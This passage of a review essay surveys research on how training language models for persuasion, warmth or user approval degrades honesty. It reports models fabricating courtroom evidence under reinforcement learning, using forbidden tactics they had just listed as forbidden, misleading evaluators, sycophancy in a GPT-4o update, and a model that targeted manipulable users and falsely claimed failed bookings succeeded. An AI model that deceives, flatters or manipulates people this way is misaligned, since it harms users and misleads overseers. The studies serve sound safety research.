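In the follow-up, some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The researchers did not compare any model before and after a training run, so this result can't show that training reduced accuracy. It does make a strict trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy less likely, since at least some models that argued from large numbers of facts were also more accurate than people.

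False claims also appeared to help persuade people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims. If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Thirteen groups is a small sample, but a separate analysis also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

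The listeners were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

This fits the earlier regression, in which swapping a true claim for a false one made no detectable difference. It also means a developer who optimizes for persuasion can't count on listeners to penalize errors. If a false claim is easier to produce than a true one and works just as well, nothing in the training favors the true one.

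### Reinforcement learning on a change of belief

Selecting among 12 replies is fairly mild optimization. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) optimized more strongly by training the persuading model itself with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for changing the listener's beliefs.

Their main setting is a courtroom game based on 1,221 real trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model in training plays the prosecutor and has a numbered list of evidence. Another language model plays the judge, sees only what the prosecutor presents, and reports a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The reward is

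$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where μ₀ is the judge's starting probability of guilt, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and r_f is a small bonus for using the right format. Moving the judge from 0.1 to 0.9 earns 0.8 plus any bonus, whether the evidence was real or invented. (Rewards based on sales, votes or clicks can have the same gap.)

The fixed list makes fabrication much easier to identify than it is in an open debate. A claim counts as fabricated if it introduces a specific fact, such as a witness, an object or a date, that is not in the evidence or the case description.

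Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps. Against a skeptical judge whose belief started at 0.1, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

In one case, about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained model cited made-up surveillance video from a pub. It fabricated evidence even though the prompt instructed it to be honest about what it presented and the training included a small KL penalty.

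Both models also fabricated more in tasks outside their training, when they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist giving advice about energy levels. After training against a skeptical judge, the model used false information in nearly every game, compared with 73 percent of games after training against a neutral judge.

Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. The researchers collected false claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each one was a true fact about the case. Models from later in training accepted more of these claims than earlier models did, and all of the models made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the prosecutor's argument. Training rewarded fabrication, and it also seems to have weakened the models' ability to tell real evidence from invented evidence.

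### Why false claims helped in one setting and not the other

Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 games to see which of 42 persuasion tactics were associated with larger shifts in belief, after adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Giving false information, distorting real evidence and telling the judge what to believe were among the tactics with the strongest positive associations. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts.

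This result can be consistent with the finding that fabrication doesn't help, because the regression in the *Science* study held the total number of claims constant, while the courtroom analysis did not. A prosecutor who invents a witness also makes an additional claim, so some of the apparent benefit of lying could come from saying more.

The number of true claims available also differs between tasks. Someone arguing about housing policy can always find another real statistic, so a persuasive model doesn't need to invent any. A prosecutor with a dozen items of evidence, several of which help the defense, soon runs out of true claims and can add new ones only by making them up. A salesperson with a mediocre product has a similar problem.

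The courtroom listener was also unusually trusting. The judge's instructions said that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but whatever the prosecutor revealed was "always true". Under that rule, an invented confession counts as much as a real one. People have no such rule, but the 2026 follow-up suggests that they rarely catch false claims either, so this difference may matter less than it seems.

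Finally, training can change what a model writes much more than selection can. Picking the best of 12 candidates makes any particular reply at most 12 times as likely, so a reply that the model would write once in a million attempts stays very rare. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so a rare trick that earns a high reward can become routine.

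Neither group varied these features one at a time, so each one's contribution is unknown. The limited evidence and the stronger optimization seem to matter most. If so, the *Science* figure of 2.22 points is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer trained a model directly on persuasion.

### Which remedies gave the best balance

Wei and colleagues tested several remedies with the skeptical judge. They scored each remedy on how far the model shifted the judge's belief and how many of 11 "misaligned" tactics it used per game. Those tactics include giving false information, but also making threats, impersonating an authority and dictating the judge's belief.

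Before any reinforcement learning, listing the allowed and forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced use of the forbidden ones by 6 percent for the smaller model and 14 percent for the larger one. SFT on arguments in which an automated checker had found no forbidden tactics reduced their use further. Both improvements largely disappeared once the models were trained on belief change alone. The models sometimes listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their written reasoning, then used them in the argument that followed.

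An additional training objective taught the models to identify false claims almost perfectly, but it did even less to reduce forbidden tactics. The models used about as many as before.

Penalizing forbidden tactics in the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden tactic the checker found, so using one tactic canceled the gain from raising the probability of guilt by 30 percentage points. They combined this penalty with the list of tactics in the prompt and, in some runs, with SFT on clean arguments written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the changes after 200 steps.

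| Training | Model | Forbidden tactics per game | Shift in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and penalty | Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Prompt and penalty | Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Prompt, penalty and clean arguments | Qwen3-4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Prompt, penalty and clean arguments | Qwen3-8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The full combination gave the best balance, with a frontier comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Clean arguments that the small models wrote themselves added little, probably because the models needed examples of honest arguments better than their own. The remedies ranked similarly when a different language model was the judge.

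The penalty still reduced persuasion considerably. With the original reward, the shift in belief had grown by about 76 percent for the smaller model and 132 percent for the larger one, although from slightly different starting points. Much of that growth had evidently depended on the forbidden tactics.

The same language model served as the judge, applied the penalty and later counted the forbidden tactics, so the trained models could in principle have learned to evade its detection. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of its verdicts in a sample of 30 games, including some from models trained with the penalty, so this is less of a concern.

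The totals in the table probably overstate the improvement in factual accuracy, because most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as telling the judge what probability to report. False and distorted evidence fell less.

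## Warmth and factual accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that five models made more factual errors after being trained to be warm, even though this training is only supposed to change their tone. This is more surprising than the errors that follow from training models to persuade, which rewards whatever changes people's minds. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, replied that most of the damage comes from the extra training itself, whatever its tone. The evidence suggests that warmth and extra training both reduce accuracy, but the two groups used different models and tests, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

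### Warmth, empathy and sycophancy

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, separate sycophancy from empathy, two traits that tests often fail to distinguish. Their example is a person who believes the Earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A sycophantic reply agrees that the Earth is flat, while an empathetic reply acknowledges the humiliation and can still say plainly that the Earth is round. A lecture on physics that ignores the person's feelings is neither sycophantic nor empathetic.

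Warmth is broader and shallower than empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, which includes seeming friendly and trustworthy. They measured it with an existing score called SocioT Warmth, which is roughly

$$\log \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{“My friend said”})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{“The stranger said”})}$$

where an older language model, GPT-2, supplies the probabilities. An answer that is equally likely from a friend and a stranger scores zero, and a friendlier one scores higher.

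This score often fails to match human judgments of empathy. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate the empathy of different answers to the same question, then checked whether the score ranked pairs of answers the same way. It did so for only 31 percent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Differences in length seem to be the main cause. The rankings matched for 51 percent of pairs when the two answers were about equally long, but for only 12 percent when one was empathetic and the other was short and neutral.

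That could matter here because the warm models in the *Nature* study gave shorter answers than the originals. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the answers, and the raters found the warm models warmer, so the training probably worked as intended.

### Five models trained to sound like a friend

Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, instructing it to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend without changing any facts. They then used SFT to train Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers. They compared each original model with its version after two passes through the data, because warmth rose little after that.

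If the rewrites kept the facts, nothing in the data taught the models to get things wrong. The training also didn't use user ratings, which can produce sycophancy by rewarding agreement. The researchers still expected more errors. People often soften bad news or avoid contradicting a friend, so in the human writing that models learn from, a friendly tone may often go with accommodating the other person.

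The tests covered trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions reworded as questions about a relative (MedQA), and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers leniently, marking one wrong only if it matched a known wrong answer or contradicted the right one.

The share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between tests and models, the average increase was 7.43 points, which is large for models that started with error rates between 4 and 35 percent.

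The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, uses the question of whether coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models respond that this is a myth. A warm model's response described coughing as "an interesting response" and called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

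The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the sentence expressed sadness, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and shrank to 5.24 points when it expressed admiration. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer. All the models then made more errors, and the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The warm models were already less accurate when the user suggested nothing, which means much of that gap is not due to sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, puts the gap without a suggested answer at 7.6 points in the same analysis, so the wrong suggestion added about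 3.4 points.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The abstracts of both versions of the study report error rates 10 to 30 points higher for warm models, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43 points. The breakdown by model in the 2025 version explains most of the difference. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Wrong suggestion | Sad user and wrong suggestion |
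|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.25 | 12.96 | 5.24 | 15.06 |
| Llama 70B | 4.76 | 11.45 | 4.48 | 10.18 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 2.27 | 6.80 | 6.90 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.11 | 9.15 | 13.37 | 13.90 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.69 | 20.84 | 13.16 | 27.54 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small falls in the headline range of 10 to 30 points. Only about a third of all combinations of model, added sentence and suggested answer fall in that range, and nearly all of those are from Mistral-Small or Qwen 32B. The range fairly describes those two models in difficult conversations, but not the typical effect of warmth training.

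The effect of sadness also varied by model. It greatly increased the accuracy loss for both Llama models and Qwen 32B, but GPT-4o and Mistral-Small lost less accuracy with a sad user than on plain questions. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models, was also the least affected overall.

The University of Oxford titled its 2026 press release for the study *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*. That title is broader than the researchers' own claim, which doesn't extend to every way of making a model warm.

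### Ruling out other causes

Most of the models kept their general abilities after the training, which suggests that it did not simply damage them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On MMLU, four of the five models changed by no more than about 2 points, while Llama 8B lost 8.6. None changed by more than 3 points on GSM8K. A developer who relied on these two standard tests would have missed most of the loss in factual accuracy.

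The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training hadn't broken their safeguards.

Refusals may have slightly distorted the results, because on three of the four tests the researchers excluded any answer in which a model declined the question. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the original Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm model declined 50. If the warm model got most of the extra questions it attempted wrong, they raised its error rate. Even if it got all of them wrong, they would add only about 4 percentage points on that test.

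Differences in answer length explain very little of the warm models' loss of accuracy. Their answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and longer answers were slightly more accurate. However, adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

For the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Depending on the model and condition, error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13. The 2025 version reports that on plain questions, cold Qwen 32B lost 1.2 points of accuracy, while warm Qwen 32B lost 9.7. If training on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold model should have lost more accuracy.

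The comparison with cold training is good evidence, but cold training isn't neutral. It made Llama 70B about 7 points more accurate on plain questions. Learning to be direct may itself improve accuracy, which could hide damage from the rest of the training.

Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the original models warm with only a prompt. This changes none of the models' parameters, so fine-tuning can't explain any loss of accuracy. The prompt lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy by 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, around 40 and 70 percent of the losses from warmth training. Llama 70B instead became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions, and its accuracy fell by more than 2 points only when a sad or angry user suggested a wrong answer.

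### Training with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues added a missing control by training models on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone. They suspected distribution shift, a difference between the training text and the test text. Long, meandering chats look very little like exam questions, so a model trained on them might do worse on exams even if the chats weren't made friendlier.

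They took 15,870 conversations from the collection that Ibrahim and colleagues had used and made three versions. One kept the original answers, one made every answer warm, and an "adaptive" one matched the tone to the request, such as direct for mathematics, firm when the user was mistaken and warm for personal problems. They then trained three 8-billion-parameter models on each version and ran 11 tests.

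Three of those tests (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA) draw on the same question sets as the *Nature* study. The table shows the average change in score across the three, in percentage points. The last column is from a second experiment with different training data.

| Model | Original tone | Warm | Warm, data matched to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
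| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 |

Across the three models, training on answers in their original tone lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, and training on warm answers lowered them by 5.9. On some of the other tests, the original answers gave worse results than the warm ones. In mathematics, Llama's score fell from 39 to 25 percent after training on the original answers but rose to 41 percent after training on the warm ones.

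Without this control, the whole loss in the "Warm" column would have seemed to come from warmth. Tone did make some difference. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen3 each lost 4 points more with warm answers than with the original ones, while the DeepSeek model lost 9 points less.

For the second experiment, Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, including mathematics problems, medical questions and requests for emotional support. Training on warm answers to these examples barely reduced accuracy on the three question sets.

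This result is limited evidence. Many of the examples came from the training portions of the same benchmarks, so the models had trained on questions similar to those in the tests, which could have offset a real drop in performance caused by warmth. There were also fewer than a third as many examples.

Training on the matched data may not have made the models much warmer. On CounselBench, which scores replies to mental health questions from 1 to 5 for empathy, warmth training on the chats raised Llama's score by 0.81 points and the DeepSeek model's by 0.94. With the matched data, they gained only 0.14 and 0.09, and Qwen3's score fell by 0.39. These results aren't conclusive, because CounselBench has only 100 distinct questions and other scorers found more consistent gains in empathy from warmth training. Still, the models may have kept some of their accuracy because they changed less.

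### Signs that warmth still costs something

Several of Shi and colleagues' own results support the *Nature* study. One comes from MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, such as when a user demands an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. With the matched data, making every answer warm lowered honesty from 50 to 27 percent for Llama, from 31 to 22 for Qwen3 and from 68 to 55 for the DeepSeek model. Adaptive tone scored higher than uniform warmth in all three cases and raised Qwen3 to 51 percent.

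This evidence is suggestive at best. MASK has only 125 items here, and the scores moved a lot for reasons unrelated to warmth. Training Qwen3 on the chats with no change of tone raised its score from 31 to 63 percent. In that experiment, the warm version of each model was slightly or considerably *more* honest than the version with the original tone. The matched data had no version with an unchanged tone, so we can't separate the effect of warmth from that of training there.

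The researchers also used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5 7B more empathetic. Another language model scored each reply mainly on how well it understood the user's feelings and responded to them. Smaller parts of the reward covered length and general quality, but no part checked the reply against a correct answer. Empathy on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while factual recall on TriviaQA fell from about 35 to 29 percent and honesty on MASK fell from 26 to 20.

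Scores for mathematics and TruthfulQA didn't change, so the damage was fairly narrow. The result comes from a single run on one model, with no comparison run that rewarded something other than empathy. TriviaQA required an exact match with the reference answer, which can penalize a correct reply for its wording.

Prompting provides cleaner evidence because it involves no training. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the warm prompt from the earlier study, its score fell from 74 to 58 percent on TruthfulQA and from 55 to 43 percent on MedQA. Its mathematics score rose from 39 to 65 percent, perhaps because the long prompt helped a weak model organize its reasoning.

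A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics avoided the losses on both question sets and raised the scores to 80 and 62 percent. For this model at least, the losses seem to come from being warm about everything. The same prompt preserved GPT-4o-mini's factual recall, but it made that model less empathetic in counseling than the plain prompt did.

### Why the two controls disagree

Training large models to respond coldly left them about as accurate as before, while training with no change of tone made small models less accurate. The experiments differed in at least four ways.

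| | Cold control | Original-tone control |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen 32B, Llama 70B, GPT-4o | Three models with 8 billion parameters |
| Training data | 1,617 conversations, two passes | 15,870 conversations, one pass |
| Answers in the data | Cold rewrites by GPT-4o | Original ChatGPT answers |
| Tests | Free-text answers with a lenient grader | Mostly multiple choice or exact match on the shared question sets |

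Model size probably matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model and the only one both groups trained, seems to have suffered general damage in both studies. In the *Nature* study, it lost 8.6 points on multiple-choice MMLU but almost nothing on plain factual questions. Nobody trained a cold version of it or trained the larger models with an unchanged tone.

The difference in the amount of training supports the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues' models went through about five times as many conversations in total, and the learning rate for the open models was twice as high, which made each update larger. More training gives a model more opportunity to lose earlier skills, known as forgetting.

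A multiple-choice format could hide an effect of warmth, because a model that only answers "B" cannot soften the truth the way it can in a comforting paragraph. That would explain why most of the warm models in the *Nature* study kept their MMLU scores while making more errors in free text. It would also mean that Shi and colleagues' tests were better at detecting general damage than at detecting the problem they set out to investigate.

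A less obvious difference is that ChatGPT's original answers are older and may be worse than GPT-4o's rewrites. If so, the original-tone version had a disadvantage unrelated to tone, and the comparison would understate how much warmth reduces accuracy.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could largely settle whether the warmth or the fine-tuning itself reduced accuracy. Researchers would have GPT-4o rewrite the same 1,617 conversations in a neutral tone, train Qwen 32B on them with the original settings, and ask it the same free-text questions. On plain questions, the warm Qwen 32B lost 9.7 points and the cold version lost 1.2. A loss of about 10 points in the neutral version would mean that the fine-tuning itself caused the drop, while a loss of about 1 point would mean that the warmth did.

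A full test would repeat this with small and large models, both amounts of data, and both question formats. It would also need several runs of each combination, and human ratings to check that a model that keeps its accuracy has actually become warmer.

### Users with delusions

One informal replication did include a neutral control, but it tested a different kind of failure. An independent researcher trained versions of one model on ordinary answers, warm rewrites and cold rewrites, along with some refusals of harmful requests. Each version then talked to another language model playing a user who grew more delusional over ten steps. A third model judged how well each version pushed back on the delusions.

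The warm version did worse than the neutral one and the cold version did better, which supports the view that tone has an effect beyond that of extra training. However, the test used only nine conversation scripts, and the transcripts differed less than the scores suggested. Both the warm and neutral versions encouraged a user who was guided by whispers and moon rituals. The difference was clearer when a user saw signs pointing to a particular person. The warm version replied that the universe has a way of guiding us and recommended trusting one's intuition, while the neutral version at least advised staying open to other outcomes.

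The researcher also tried smaller changes. Adding emojis to otherwise unchanged answers had no clear effect, but adding a compliment at the start seemed to make the model slightly more sycophantic.

The replication was less successful at reproducing the effect of wrong suggestions from users. These suggestions improved about as many answers as they made worse, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found a clear increase in errors. The researcher didn't have the original code or data, so differences in set-up could explain the discrepancy. Some of the grading was also questionable. On the TruthfulQA question about what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, a model that correctly reported the superstition about bad luck could lose the point for not mentioning that something might get knocked over.

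### When accuracy costs warmth

Pushing a model toward accuracy can make it colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing the model to agree. They scored sycophancy separately from failures of empathy, such as ignoring or exaggerating what the user had said about their feelings.

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4 percent of the relevant conversations and failed on empathy in 5.5 percent. A prompt that put accuracy first cut sycophancy to 7.4 percent but raised empathy failures to 41.8 percent. Sycophancy fell and empathy failures rose in all eight models, although the rise in empathy failures was statistically significant for only five.

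The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9 percent and its empathy failures to 0.9 percent, but the accuracy prompt still produced much less sycophancy. The other three models tested with all three prompts showed the same pattern.

These models evidently weren't on the trade-off frontier with their ordinary prompt, since a few paragraphs of instructions improved one trait without sacrificing the other. The result is somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the prompt by hand against the same rules they used for scoring. The test also measured resistance to pressure, so it doesn't show whether a warm model would recall more facts.

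## User approval, engagement and honesty

A model can also become agreeable without anyone writing agreeable examples for it. Developers often train on signals from users, such as a thumbs-up or a vote for the better of two answers, which makes the model produce more of whatever earns approval. This can include clearer answers, but also flattery and false answers that look right. How much honesty the model loses seems to depend largely on whether the person giving approval can check its answers.

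### Approval, engagement and the user's interests

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. An enthusiastic yes might earn a thumbs-up, and questions about the menu might keep the person talking for an hour. The most useful reply might be a short warning that does neither. A developer can record ratings and conversation length almost immediately, but may never find out what happened to the savings.

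Engagement was an early optimization target. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a reward model for the Chai chat app, based on 50 million partial conversations. The data included how many more messages each user sent, whether they asked for a different reply, and any star rating they gave. The reward model then picked the best of several candidate replies.

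Training a chatbot for user approval can make it less engaging. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis, and it started saying goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and one replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

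Across users, though, the two go together. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher on someone's first day went with 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. (People who already like a chatbot probably do more of both, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes anyone stay.)

### From a heart emoji to a reward

Han and colleagues labeled responses from real Meta AI conversations 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise. Only about 0.1 percent of responses get a heart, so they built a training set of a million examples in which 10 percent had one.

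They then trained a small Llama 3 model to estimate the probability p that a response gets a heart, by minimizing

$$-\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where y is the label. If a response did get a heart, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The result is a reward model for hearts.

Finally, a larger Llama 3 chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write the highest-scoring one. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every run, while the weight on hearts varied. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

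| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounts to a rise from 1 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. Safety scores also fell in both heart-trained versions. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which overstates the results in the last row.

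The heart reward does not measure whether an answer is true. A dull correct answer and a wrong one both usually get a zero, and the reward model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. The most visible change after training was a more cheerful tone. Han and colleagues did not test factual accuracy, and their helpfulness score comes from another reward model. Their results are good evidence that training on approval can reduce helpfulness, but only indirect evidence about honesty.

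### Raters who can't check

Suppose raters approve of 80 percent of polished answers and 50 percent of rough ones, whether or not the answers are right. Polish then raises the average reward by 0.30 and correctness raises it by nothing. In general, the reward for being right is

$$P(\text{approve}\mid\text{correct}) - P(\text{approve}\mid\text{wrong}),$$

which is zero for a rater who can't tell the difference.

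Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and computing students had ten minutes to test each one.

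The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on careful judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students usually wrote only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
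|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. The models trained on the reading task had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the trained models misled people far less often.

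The reading result has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original training code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code gave the reward model no passage. When they reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

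They then gave the model and the Arena-style reward model the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they went back to the shortened passages, the newer model learned very little, so access to the text clearly mattered. But they tested only one corrected version of one setting and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short.

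*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that withholding the passage simulates people who don't have time to check a long document. That is a fair model of some raters, but the evaluators in their own study had the passage.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It supports the simpler point about checking, because accuracy was better under the same kind of reward when both the model and its scorer had access to the evidence.

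### Leaderboards built on votes

Chatbot Arena shows visitors two models' answers to their own prompt, asks which is better, and ranks models by the votes. Wen and colleagues note that companies use such feedback to train and advertise their models, though it often comes from anonymous people who spend about a minute on each comparison. Training for a high rank therefore rewards answers that win quick approval.

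The Arena ranking may not measure user approval accurately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports systematic problems with the Arena and suggests that some of them came from successive design choices and concessions to large providers.

The corrected reading experiment shows that training on votes doesn't have to make a model less accurate. It doesn't show what happens when a company tunes a commercial chatbot for the leaderboard, where voters ask about all kinds of topics and often have no text to check the answers against.

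### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two accounts of its sycophantic GPT‑4o update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company trains with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with newer data and changes to memory.

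Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a simple weighted sum shows how this can happen. If the existing signals have a total weight of 1 and a developer adds another with a weight of 0.3, the existing signals' share falls to 77 percent even though their weights haven't changed.

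Before OpenAI released the update, results on the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

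The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training on thumbs ratings had taught the model to flatter people, the flattery would have counted as an improvement in a trial that used the same kind of ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

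Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioral problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, let some users try updates early, and announce even small updates.

This is strong evidence that sycophancy can get worse in a major product without the usual tests detecting it, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no measurements, and had changed several things at once, so the thumbs signal's contribution is unknown.

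### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

An average across all users can also hide harm to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the answers that had received especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process. The four settings produced different failures:

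- In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted approval for it.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about a harmful choice, such as trying smoking for the first time, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

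At first, every simulated user rewarded this sort of behavior, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2 percent of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behavior only with them, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

A model that misbehaves with 2 percent of users raises the overall rate of bad answers by at most 2 percentage points. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity therefore showed no difference between this model and the original.

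The remedies were disappointing. Safety examples, even at up to 75 percent of the training data, improved scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy chats. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

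Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would. It shows that a small group of such users can be enough to teach a model bad behavior, if the model can identify them. Paid raters are harder to target this way because the model usually knows nothing about them.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

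In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used audiences that weren't designed to reward dishonesty. They had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

The researchers trained each model to imitate the winning messages. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material. The table shows the results for text feedback.

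| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
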